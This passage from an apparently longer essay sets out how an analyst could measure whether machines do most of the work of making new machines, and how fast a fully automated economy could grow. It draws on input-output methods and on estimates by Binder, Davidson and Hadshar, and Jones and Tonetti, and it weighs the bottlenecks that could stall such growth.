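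In this calculation, automating the component makers would matter more than automating the robot plant. If the robot plant replaced all its remaining workers with machines at the same cost, the labor share of the robot would fall from 35% to 25%. If the component makers replaced only half of theirs, it would fall to 22.5%. A judge should therefore give more weight to automation at suppliers of gears and castings than to a robot factory that runs without workers.

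For a whole economy, an analyst does the same calculation with matrices. Let **A** be the table of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own sales, with one column for each buyer. Let **w** be the row of wages per dollar of sales and **k** the row of payments to capital. The labor shares through the whole chain, **λ**, must satisfy **λ** = **w** + **λA**, so

**λ** = **w**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹ and **κ** = **k**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹,

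where **I** is the identity matrix and **κ** is the row of network-adjusted capital shares. The inverse adds up all the earlier rounds of suppliers at once, just as 1/(1 − r) added up the rounds of extra parts. If every dollar goes to wages, capital or another industry in the table, the two shares of each good add up to 100%.

### How the share can mislead

The capital share can change without any change in how people and machines work, because it measures payments. Suppose the robot plant has no competitors and doubles its price to $200. Its wages and its spending on components stay the same, so the labor in each robot still costs $35. That is now 17.5% of the price instead of 35%. The capital share has risen from 65% to 82.5%, although every worker in the chain does the same job as before. A shortage of robots, which is likely during a rush to build them, could have this effect for years.

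Land rent causes a similar error. Valentinyi and Herrendorf (2008), in *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level*, found that capital's share of income in American agriculture was more than twice its share in construction. Land explains most of agriculture's high capital share, since land's share of income is far larger there than in any other sector, so the gap does not show that farms are twice as automated as building sites. The error is small for the economy as a whole, where natural resources earn less than 5% of income, but it could be large for the mines that supply a robot industry. Land rent also makes the highest capital share in any industry a weak indicator, since the industry with that share may collect rent and make no machines.

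The most serious weakness is that an input-output table treats a firm that buys a new machine to keep as a final buyer, so the machine doesn't appear among the firm's yearly inputs. The income the machine later earns counts as capital income, even if workers built the machine by hand. *What remains scarce after AGI (2026)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises this point. In a sense nothing has ever been completely automated, because people helped make the machines that automated the final step.

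An analyst can correct for this by treating the equipment that wears out each year as another input. Suppose the robot plant and the component makers each wear out $10 worth of machinery for every $100 of sales, and labor makes up 60% of the cost of that machinery. The labor share of components then rises from 50% to 57.5%, and the robot's rises from 35% to about 45%. In the general formula, **A** becomes **A** + **D**, where **D** records the equipment that each industry wears out per dollar of sales.

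The Stanford lab writes that a share of 100% "reflects a full self-replication loop". This is true of a complete group of industries that make each other's equipment, but not of one industry by itself. An electronics industry could reach 100% while people still built all its chip-making machines and the buildings that house them. The loop closes only when the shares of machine tools, construction, power equipment and the other capital goods also approach 100%. The same applies to software and research, which American statisticians count as capital. The calculation omits the engineers who designed the robot unless the analyst treats software and research as inputs that people helped to make.

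All these errors make production look more automated than it is, but rising wages can make it look less automated. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, and 35% of that pays for 1,000 hours of human work at $35 an hour. Some years later the robot costs $20,000, labor is still 35% of the price, and the few people with the necessary skills earn $70 an hour. The robot now takes only 100 hours of human work, 90% less than before, but the capital share has not changed.

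### When robots can multiply without more workers

A capital share describes current production. It cannot show whether robots could replace the remaining workers, since a firm may employ people only because they are cheaper. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, ask what conditions robot production must meet for robots to multiply when the number of workers is fixed. In their model, every industry, including robot-making, combines machinery with tasks such as assembly or inspection that either people or robots can do.

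Ray and Mookherjee's self-replication condition assumes that machinery is free and unlimited and that robots do all the tasks in robot production. The condition holds if one unit of robot work can then produce more than one unit of new robot work, in which case robots can sustain their own production. If one unit produces less than one, people have to make up the difference, however much machinery is available.

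In their worked example, the output of robot work, R, depends on machinery K and tasks T:

R = 1 / (1/(2K) + 1/(2T)).

R never exceeds 2T, however large K becomes. If one unit of robot work performs ν units of tasks, it can therefore produce at most 2ν units of new robot work, so the condition holds only if ν is greater than 1/2. Robots with ν = 0.4 can produce at most 0.8 units of new robot work for each unit used, while robots with ν = 0.6 can produce up to 1.2.

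The threshold depends on how easily extra machinery can make up for a shortage of task work. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If α is the weight of machinery in robot production, the condition for σ below 1 is

ν > (1 − α)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

With α at 1/2, ν has to exceed 0.79 if σ is 0.25, but only 0.125 if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, the condition always holds, since enough machinery can make up for almost any shortage of robot skill. People who expect robots to multiply and people who don't disagree partly about σ. A factory where better fixtures and conveyors can replace most handwork can run with much less capable robots than one where someone must always reach inside and connect the wires.

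When the condition holds, the price of robot work can rise only so far relative to the cost of renting machinery, because firms can always make robots without people. If some households are also patient enough to keep saving, income per person grows without limit even if technology never improves. Every industry that keeps growing moves toward full automation, though perhaps gradually. When the condition fails, making robots still requires people. Wages rise as labor becomes scarce, robot prices rise with them, and automation slows.

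One way to test for a closed cycle is to check how robot prices respond to wages. If labor makes up 45% of a robot's cost across the whole supply chain, including the replacement of worn machines, then a 10% rise in all wages should add about 4.5% to that cost. In a closed cycle it should add nothing. The evidence will be noisy because better designs also lower prices, but a robot industry that must raise its prices whenever wages rise still depends on human labor.

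The condition also applies to the network. Growth takes off in the model if the condition holds for one type of capital good in an essential industry, together with all the robots needed directly or indirectly to produce it. But the condition describes what the technology would allow in the long run, and robots that barely meet it might multiply very slowly, so meeting it is not evidence that an explosion has begun.

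*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey that the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, includes a way to measure how fast machines can build more machines. In its simplest case, machines can do everything workers do, and output is AK + BL, where K is capital and L is labor. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The automated factories in the first section produced $40 million worth of goods a year with $100 million worth of equipment, so their A is 0.4.

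Trammell and Korinek also describe a case that could easily mislead someone who watched only national statistics. Suppose machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods and services still require people in the usual proportions. If capital has a weight of a quarter in producing them and the stock of machines grows 40% a year, consumption grows about 9% a year and labor's share of national income stays constant. Trammell and Korinek consider this an edge case because it depends on one particular form of the production function, and they expect labor's share to fall in most versions of full automation. Still, a steady national labor share does not rule out a closed cycle among the industries that make capital goods, so those industries need to be measured separately.

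### What a judge can measure now, and what someone would have to collect

The input-output tables are good enough for a baseline. An analyst can use them to calculate the network-adjusted capital share of each American capital-goods industry for 2017, the latest year with detailed figures. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder uses historical tables that go back to 1947. An analyst could use these to measure how far the shares moved during seventy years of ordinary automation, and so how large a change would be unusual. An analyst could remove land rent with Valentinyi and Herrendorf's method, which divides capital income among land, buildings and equipment. Monopoly profit is harder to remove because statisticians usually calculate capital income as whatever is left after wages, which includes profit.

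Government surveys also record how many hours people work in each industry. Using hours per dollar of sales in the formula instead of wages gives the human hours behind each dollar's worth of robots. Adjusting for prices with a price index, or preferably counting the robots, converts this to hours per robot. This measure avoids the problems with profits, rents and wages, and comes much closer to showing who does the work.

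The estimate would be rough. Even a table of 402 industries combines robot plants with makers of other machinery, so one highly automated plant would hardly change the average. The American tables also don't trace production abroad. If the hypothetical robot plant bought $20 of its $50 worth of components abroad and the analyst ignored the labor in them, the labor share would seem to be 25% instead of 35%. An industry could appear to automate by moving its most labor-intensive work to another country.

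Remote control causes the same problem in a newer form. Freitas and Zachary (1981) noted that the lunar factory could copy its own structure while workers on Earth operated it by remote control and supplied the information. A robot in an Ohio factory may likewise have an operator in Manila, who does not appear in any American survey of manufacturing hours.

Filling these gaps would require collecting data on human hours per robot directly. An auditor could choose a few widely sold robots and machine tools, get the parts list for each, and ask every important supplier how many hours of human work went into its parts. The count should include maintenance, transport, design and remote operation, and a share of the hours it took to build the plant and its equipment. The audit would not have to trace every part. In the invented example, the robot plant and two rounds of component suppliers account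 for $34 of the $35 in wages. The machines those firms use would need their own audits, but a few common types probably make up most of them. Getting suppliers to answer would be harder than adding up the hours, because many keep their staffing and costs secret.

Trammell and Korinek warn against counting how many job tasks on a fixed list robots can do, though this would be easier than recording hours. New and often more complex tasks keep appearing as machines take over old ones, so a fixed list can make full automation seem closer than it is. A record of hours includes the new tasks, as long as the auditors ask about all the work and not only the jobs that existed when they started.

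With such a record, a judge could quantify the requirement that machines do "most of the work". Suppose the output of capital goods triples in five years, as the definition requires, while the total human hours spent making them stay the same. Hours per unit have fallen by two-thirds, so people do a third of the work that the earlier methods would have needed. If total hours rise by half, people still do half of that work, and the case is borderline. If hours double, people do two-thirds of it, and the growth has depended mainly on hiring. Simpler designs can also reduce hours, for example if a new robot has half as many joints, so the auditors should record which tasks machines took over and which disappeared.

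## Calculating how fast machines could multiply

An analyst who finds that machines do most of the work of making new machines also needs to know how fast to expect growth. If automated factories should double every year but a highly automated region takes fifteen years to double its output, either the measurement of automation is wrong or something is holding the region back. Analysts can estimate the rate before such factories exist, because it depends mainly on how much a piece of equipment produces in a year compared with what it costs to build.

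### One industry that makes its own equipment

Imagine an industry that makes everything it uses, including its robots. For each dollar of yearly output, it needs 70 cents' worth of machines and buildings and uses up 50 cents' worth of its own goods as materials and energy. Its equipment wears out at 8% a year, and the owners reinvest everything they can.

A dollar's worth of equipment then produces $1.43 worth of goods a year (1/0.7). Half of that goes back into production as materials and energy, which leaves 71 cents. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 8 cents, so the owners can add 63 cents' worth of new equipment for every dollar's worth they already have. In symbols,

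g = (1 − m)/k − δ = 0.5/0.7 − 0.08 = 0.63,

where g is the continuous growth rate, m is the materials and energy used per dollar of output, k is the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. At this rate the industry doubles in 1.1 years. Wages do not appear because robots do the work, and the robots are part of k.

| Change to the example | Growth rate | Doubling time |
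|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.1 years |
| Equipment wears out twice as fast (16% a year) | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| Materials and energy take 60 cents per dollar of output | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| Output requires twice as much equipment ($1.40) | 0.28 | 2.5 years |
| The same equipment runs twice as many hours (35 cents) | 1.35 | 0.5 years |
| Owners reinvest only a fifth of output after materials and energy | 0.06 | 11 years |

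Of the technical figures, the amount of equipment per dollar of output has the largest effect. The last row is the most important because it assumes that a fifth is reinvested, roughly the share people reinvest today. The industry in that row is fully automated and copies itself, yet it grows more slowly than China did during its long boom.

In the comments under Davidson and Hadshar's note, one of them acknowledged that their estimates assume full reinvestment, and that robots would double five times more slowly if people kept consuming 80% of output. In the example above, the slowdown is tenfold because the owners have to replace worn-out equipment before they can add more.

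### Many industries growing together

A foundry needs electricity and a power station needs castings, so no industry can grow on its own output alone. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which a group of industries can grow together, given what each needs from the others, if their owners reinvest everything.

In the first section's two invented industries, a dollar's worth of materials takes 20 cents of materials and 10 cents of machinery to make, and a dollar's worth of machinery takes 30 cents of materials and 20 cents of machinery. The materials industry also needs $2 of installed machinery for each dollar of yearly output, and the machinery industry needs $1. Suppose robots now do all the work at no cost and a tenth of the machinery wears out each year.

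| $ million | Original mix | Fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Materials produced in a year | 100 | 37.5 |
| Machinery produced in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Machinery used up as an input | 30 | 23.75 |
| Machinery that replaces worn-out machinery | 30 | 17.5 |
| Machinery left for expansion | 40 | 58.75 |
| Machinery already installed | 300 | 175 |
| Growth rate (expansion ÷ installed) | 13% | 34% |

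In the original mix, $50 million of the materials can't be used for expansion, and the machinery that makes them still wears out. If the materials industry shrinks until it makes only what production requires, growth rises from 13% to 34%. If it shrank further, the machinery industry would run short of materials. The von Neumann growth rate of this small economy is therefore 34%.

With hundreds of industries, an analyst has to solve

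(**I** − **A** − **D**)**v** = g**Bv**.

**A** and **D** are the tables of yearly inputs and worn-out equipment from the previous section, **B** is the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and **v** is the size of each industry. The left side is what remains of each good after production and replacement. The right side is what the industries together need to expand at rate g. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a solution in which no industry has a negative size, and the g in that solution is the von Neumann growth rate. With one industry, the equation reduces to the earlier formula.

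### Binder's result for American industry

In part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, using the 2017 tables. He takes the figures for equipment and buildings from separate government accounts and adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants, because factories depend on those too. The total comes to about $34 trillion.

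These accounts cover only about 70 broad industries, so a maker of machine tools gets the same ratio of equipment to output as a maker of air conditioners. That ratio has a large effect on growth, so the result is less precise than you might expect from a calculation with 398 industries.

Binder finds that the economy could grow at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year if labor were free. He then adds the cost of the machines that replace workers. A $30,000 robot body works around the clock and does the physical work of about four people. An eight-chip server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, does the mental work of about 130. In the mix of output that grows fastest, robots make up 1.4% and data centers 0.5%, and the growth rate falls only to 0.56.

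Nobody yet sells a robot that can do this. The figure for servers is even less certain, because it relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. When Binder makes robots and computing ten times as expensive, growth falls to 0.33 per year and the doubling time lengthens from 1.2 years to 2.1, though he writes in his later essay that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate.

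Part 1 then adds other costs one at a time. The table shows the growth rate after each step, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Costs included so far | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
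| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| Higher consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

Binder's main result of 0.59 is higher than the 0.56, even though it includes more costs, because it assumes that factories run day and night, stopping only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. Robots make round-the-clock operation plausible. With no stops at all, the rate would be 0.95. Heavier use might wear machines out faster, but Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, growth with round-the-clock operation would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower.

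Output takes 1.10/g years to triple, which is a little under two years at 0.59, 3.4 years at 0.32 and 4.8 years at 0.23. The slowest case in the table therefore only just meets the definition's five-year limit. If robots and computing also cost ten times as much, a fully automated economy could miss that limit.

Other rich countries give similar results. Assuming labor is free and using a coarser table of 45 industries, Binder gets 0.54 for the United States and a range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. He sets aside Ireland, where multinational companies book profits they earned elsewhere, and Britain, where the data on equipment look faulty. German and French factories use much the same technology, so such a large gap probably comes partly from how statisticians value equipment. The comparison leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

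These results counter the common objection that factories and machines inherently take too long to reproduce themselves, but they do not show that an industrial explosion is likely. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing a podcast interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because Binder assumes full automation from the start. Estimating the probability requires separate judgments about whether AI and robots will be able to do all the necessary work, whether governments will allow it and whether owners will reinvest enough. The rates also describe an economy that has already shifted toward heavy industry, so growth in the first years could be quite different.

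### How much people would consume

Consumption causes the largest reduction in the table. To estimate it, Binder uses a standard model, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The best growth rate is then

g = (r − ρ)/η,

where r is the growth rate with everything reinvested. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. A ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5 reproduce Binder's figures to within rounding. With r at 0.59, they give 0.49/1.5, or about 0.33.

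Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which would put growth at 0.49 down to 0.25. The model also leaves out rivals. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, which gives the second a strong reason to consume less. But people who expect a war or a catastrophe might prefer to consume what they have while they can.

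It is hard to say which of these pressures would be stronger, and production data cannot settle the question. Anyone judging whether an explosion is under way should therefore record how much of their output the owners of automated factories reinvest. If growth is slow and reinvestment is low, the machines may still be as capable as Binder assumes, but if owners are reinvesting nearly everything, his technical assumptions are probably wrong.

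### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

The formulas so far assume that new equipment starts work as soon as someone makes it. Suppose instead that each unit of equipment produces a units of new equipment a year, after wear, and that these start work τ years later. Growth at any moment then depends on how much equipment existed τ years earlier. If equipment grows at a steady rate g, there was less of it then by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

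g = a·e^(−gτ).

Because g appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With a = 1 and a delay of half a year, guessing g = 0.70 gives e^(−0.35), which rounds to 0.70, matching the guess.

| Delay | Growth rate if a = 1 | Growth rate if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 1.13 |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 0.60 |

A two-year delay more than halves growth in the middle column. In an economy growing 3% a year, the same delay would hardly matter, because the economy would be only about 6% larger by the time a factory opened. Better machines also help less when delays are long. Doubling *a* doubles growth if there is no delay, but raises it by only about 40% if the delay is two years.

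Binder's full calculation assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which each make up about half of the capital in the fastest-growing mix. A six-month average corresponds to a building that takes about a year to finish, since some materials arrive at the start of the work and others just before the end. This assumption is optimistic but not extreme, because most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

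Delays of about this length reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.66, before accounting for the extra mining and energy needed. If buildings took four years to complete, growth would fall to 0.48, but the economy would still double in under a year and a half. Delays alone would bring growth down to ordinary rates only if they were much longer than those of most factories.

### Why older methods could make growth faster

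Part 1 assumes the production methods of 2017, with a robot or a computer in place of every worker. In part 3 of the series, Binder lets the methods change, but only to ones that firms use now or have used before. His central estimate of the growth rate is then between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling every four to eight months.

Part of the gain comes from leaving out what only people need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With this change, and with construction as fast as the fastest projects so far, growth is 0.88. Binder then considers three more changes:

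- Average plants could adopt some of the practices of the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap.
- Firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because almost all its useful life comes when it is a negligible part of the total.
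- Firms could use more robots and less of other equipment, since Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost only about 8% as much as the workers they replace.

All four changes together give 1.28, or 1.41 with more ambitious savings on equipment. The higher figure is weak because it depends on the AI model Claude's estimates of how much cheaper each type of equipment could be, which are not based on measurements.

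Binder also repeats the free-labor calculation with older American tables and finds that the growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Over those seventy years, engineers mostly saved labor by adding machinery, which made workers more productive but also meant that each dollar of output required more equipment.

An invented example shows why robots could reverse the choice between an old steel mill and a modern one. For each dollar of yearly output, the old mill needs 50 cents' worth of equipment and 40 cents of wages, while the modern one needs $1.50 worth of equipment and 10 cents of wages. Each year, the owner also pays interest on the equipment and loses some of its value to wear.

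| Yearly cost per dollar of output | Old mill | Modern mill |
|---|---|---|
| Today: 5% interest, 8% wear, full wages | 46.5 cents | 29.5 cents |
| Fast growth: 60% interest, 8% wear, robots at 8% of wages | 37.2 cents | 102.8 cents |

Interest is so high in the second row because money invested in a steel mill could instead go into factories that nearly double in a year. The modern mill is cheaper today, but the old one would be much cheaper in an economy growing that fast.

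To estimate how much this could matter, Binder lets the economy use the best method for each of 97 goods from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. If he includes only goods he can compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, with little adjustment, and leaves out what only people need, growth reaches 1.12. With all 97 goods and most of the other changes, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84. The higher range depends on comparing different generations of machinery by their inflation-adjusted prices, which is much less reliable.

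In the seventy years after 1947, new inventions made American industry slower at reproducing itself. People who expect an industrial explosion often call an estimate based on fixed technology conservative, since new inventions should only make growth faster, but this history is a reason for some caution. The trend will reverse only if engineers start trying to save equipment instead of labor, which they would have a strong incentive to do once robots were cheap.

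### Two simpler estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at an initial doubling time of about a year by two much simpler methods. One compares what American factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note prints billions by mistake). Factories would therefore take about two years to produce their own value. Construction time and the cost of robots would lengthen this. Running the factories at night could shorten it, and better management by AI might shorten it by a factor of two to four, so Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.

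The two-year estimate leaves out compounding. If new equipment starts work immediately, growth is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time is 1.4 years. Wear of 8% a year raises the doubling time to 1.7 years. More seriously, the estimate leaves out the industries that supply manufacturers with ore, electricity and transport, which would also have to expand. The $5.4 trillion excludes those industries' equipment, whereas Binder's method includes it.

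The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that matched a very good worker and ran day and night might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. Robots cost roughly $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled in one year, that year's production would have to pay for the new factories in full, making this part of the price ten times higher. For the number to double in five months, builders would also have to finish factories in weeks. These corrections raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back down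 to about one year.

The time a robot takes to pay for itself is a poor guide to growth, as Binder's figures show. His $30,000 robot replaces labor at $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy that uses it takes about a year to double. Most of that economy's output is construction, machinery, metals and other goods, and cheaper robots do little to speed up a steel mill. Davidson and Hadshar also give this estimate less weight than the one based on factories.

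These estimates agree with Binder's, but the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, for suggesting the comparison of factories. Binder thanks Davidson for comments, and both calculations use US government accounts of American equipment. If those accounts understate the cost of building a new factory, both calculations overstate how fast machines could multiply.

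### How quickly growth could accelerate

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots and other machines more cheaply. Halving the cost of equipment in the one-industry example would lower k from 0.70 to 0.35 and raise growth from 0.63 to 1.35.

They used experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount made so far, to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

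| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, an investment firm) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

The range of one to five leaves out the slow end of the last three rows, although an industrial explosion would need plenty of chemicals and energy. The only figure for robots comes without its raw data. The agricultural figures count doublings of research spending instead of production, so applying them to robots means assuming that research grows as fast as the number of robots.

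Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one type of equipment became cheaper more slowly than the rest, it could hold back growth. Delays would also hold it back. If new factories take two years to start work, halving the cost of equipment (moving from a = 1 to a = 2 in the table of delays) raises growth only from 0.43 to 0.60. Growth could therefore accelerate much less than the experience curves suggest, unless builders also learned to work faster.

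Commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's note, a reader argued that if the AI in charge were more intelligent than people, it would learn more from every robot, so costs would fall faster with each doubling. One of the note's two writers replied that this would probably be a one-time gain. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, growth might reach a given speed with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but later doublings would cut costs by the same proportion as before. Neither had data on this, since every experience curve so far describes human learning.

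### Whether there is a maximum speed

To estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply, Davidson and Hadshar extend the experience curves to about 100 trillion humanoid robots, the limit that sunlight sets. That is roughly a billion times as many as manufacturers had made by 2025. The doubling time falls from a year to between a few days and less than a second, depending on the curve they use. No known method could build a robot in less than a second, so the curves are not much use this far from present experience.

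Davidson and Hadshar also looked at how fast living things multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats take about six weeks. They concluded that days or weeks was a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time, and compared this to using a cheetah to judge how fast a vehicle can go. One of the two authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term. The shortest possible doubling time for machines could be shorter than a fly's, because engineers might do better than evolution, or longer, because flies cannot build the machines that make everything else. The biological examples show only that something fairly complex can copy itself within days.

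Energy sets a firmer limit. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power*, Binder bases this limit on the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If solar panels have a payback time of T years and supply all the energy, they cannot multiply faster than 1/T a year, even if nothing else limits them. Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note cited a review that put the payback time of existing solar panels at one to four years, and a Brazilian study that found a payback time of about half a year for a wind turbine.

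| Energy payback time | Highest possible growth rate | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 4 months |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 8 months |
| 4 years | 0.25 | 2.8 years |

In an economy that ran entirely on solar power, panels with a four-year payback time would rule out Binder's main result of 0.59, and even a one-year payback time would rule out nearly all of the range in part 3. The real limits are lower still, because factories, batteries and power lines also take energy to build.

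These limits apply to current panels, and better designs could raise them. As a third reader pointed out, some plants double within days on sunlight alone, so physics doesn't require a payback time of a year. Binder traces the minimum to the mass of material in a power system and the energy needed to produce each kilogram. If solar-powered industry is growing faster than 1.0 a year, it is therefore probably using much lighter panels, less energy-intensive materials or a large supply of energy from another source.

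## Finding what could stall the process

The growth rates in the previous section hold only if every input can expand along with the others. An input that can't will limit the rest, and prices and quantities usually show which one it is. Suppose we suspect that robot factories are short of gearboxes. If the price of gearboxes triples while gearbox output rises only 5% a year, gearboxes are a bottleneck. If the price triples and output doubles, suppliers are already removing the bottleneck. If output is flat and the price is falling, demand for gearboxes is weak and something else is limiting growth.

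### Tasks that only people can do

Many economists expect human work to be the bottleneck. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call a task a weak link if production needs it and more of something else can't easily replace it. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, people do 5% of all tasks, and the amount of work they do never changes. Machines do the other 95% and expand it to x times its starting level. Total output is then

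Y = 1/(0.05 + 0.95/x).

| Machine tasks (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Share of spending that goes to the human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 51% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| No limit | 20 | 100% |

If the elasticity (σ) is 0.5, output can't rise above 20 times its starting level (1/0.05), however much the machines do. For other elasticities the limit is 20^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level, which is 8,000 at 0.75 but only 3.6 at 0.3 and 2.1 at 0.2.

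The last column shows what an observer would see. If human tasks are holding production back, a few occupations account for a growing share of the cost of each machine while the amount of work they do hardly rises. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues more generally that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

There is decent evidence that σ is low. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the mean estimate from a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labor, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. An input's share of income falls like this when it becomes abundant but the things it must be used with do not. But σ is probably higher over ten years than over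 one, because engineers can redesign a product to eliminate a difficult task, for example by replacing hand wiring with snap-together connectors.

The limit also rises if people can change jobs. Suppose people did every task at the start, and everyone replaced by a machine moves to the remaining 5% of tasks. Each of those tasks then has 20 times as many workers, and with σ at 0.5 the limit rises from 20 to 400. In practice, many of the displaced workers would need years of training first.

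By definition, an industrial explosion requires output to triple. With a fixed amount of human work, output can triple only if people's share of the tasks is below 3^(−(1−σ)/σ). That is 33% if σ is 0.5, 7.7% if it is 0.3 and 1.2% if it is 0.2. Weak links could therefore prevent an explosion, or only end one after a few years, depending on σ, which economists know only roughly.

### How soon machines could take over the last tasks

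Binder can accept all this arithmetic because he assumes people do none of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do everything. Their main disagreement with people who expect an explosion soon is about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

Their examples of tasks that people may still do for several decades are caring for a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Electrical work is the only one of these that factories obviously need in order to multiply. Someone judging the process should therefore apply the formula to the industries that make capital goods, not to the whole economy. The share of human-only tasks in those industries could be much smaller than 5%, or larger if construction and repair prove hard to automate.

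Jones and Tonetti simulate what happens when automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving at their past pace, and in the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The results have changed with each version of the paper.

| Version (2026) | Past pace: income per person in 2060, compared with the old trend | Computer-industry pace: growth in 2030 | Computer-industry pace: growth in 2040 |
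|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19% higher | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| March | 13% higher | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May | 15% higher | 7.3% | 13.0% |

At the past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in the March version. At the computer industry's pace, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks still require people. Even at 13% growth, output takes nine years to triple, so the faster simulation would still be well short of the definition by 2040. But a decade later, income in the May version is 23.5 times the old trend. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

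The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts the model but disagrees with its timing. He expects robots to match typical human workers at general-purpose labor by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks the weak links after 2030 will mostly be things like energy.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. A short calculation shows how much the time for this share to fall to 5% depends on the pace of automation. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as in the simulation based on past automation, it takes almost 80 years. At 4%, the initial rate in the faster simulation, it takes 33 years, and at 20% it takes about six. Seventy years of history support the slower rates, but no earlier machine could learn new tasks as generally as current AI systems can. Bayesian Investor's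 main evidence for the faster rate is that AI systems can complete increasingly long computer tasks, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the pace of automation depends on growth itself. Production generates data, which firms use to train AI that improves their existing machines and lets them automate more tasks. If the stock of capital is fixed, the last tasks still take very long to automate. The human share eventually falls as a power of time, not by a constant percentage each year. If it were proportional to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20 and then take until year 40 to halve again.

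If firms can also reinvest in more capital, growth becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are very poor substitutes and each extra piece of data helps much less than the last. That time could still be ten years or two hundred. Wages would be a clue, because in this model they stop rising as the economy approaches full automation, whereas they should keep rising if a fixed set of essential tasks still needs people.

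Farboodi and colleagues also describe an intermediate stage in which a core group of industries automates quickly, because its data are mostly useful within the group, while the rest of the economy lags. If that core made robots but not castings or buildings, its rapid automation could look like the start of an explosion and then stall.

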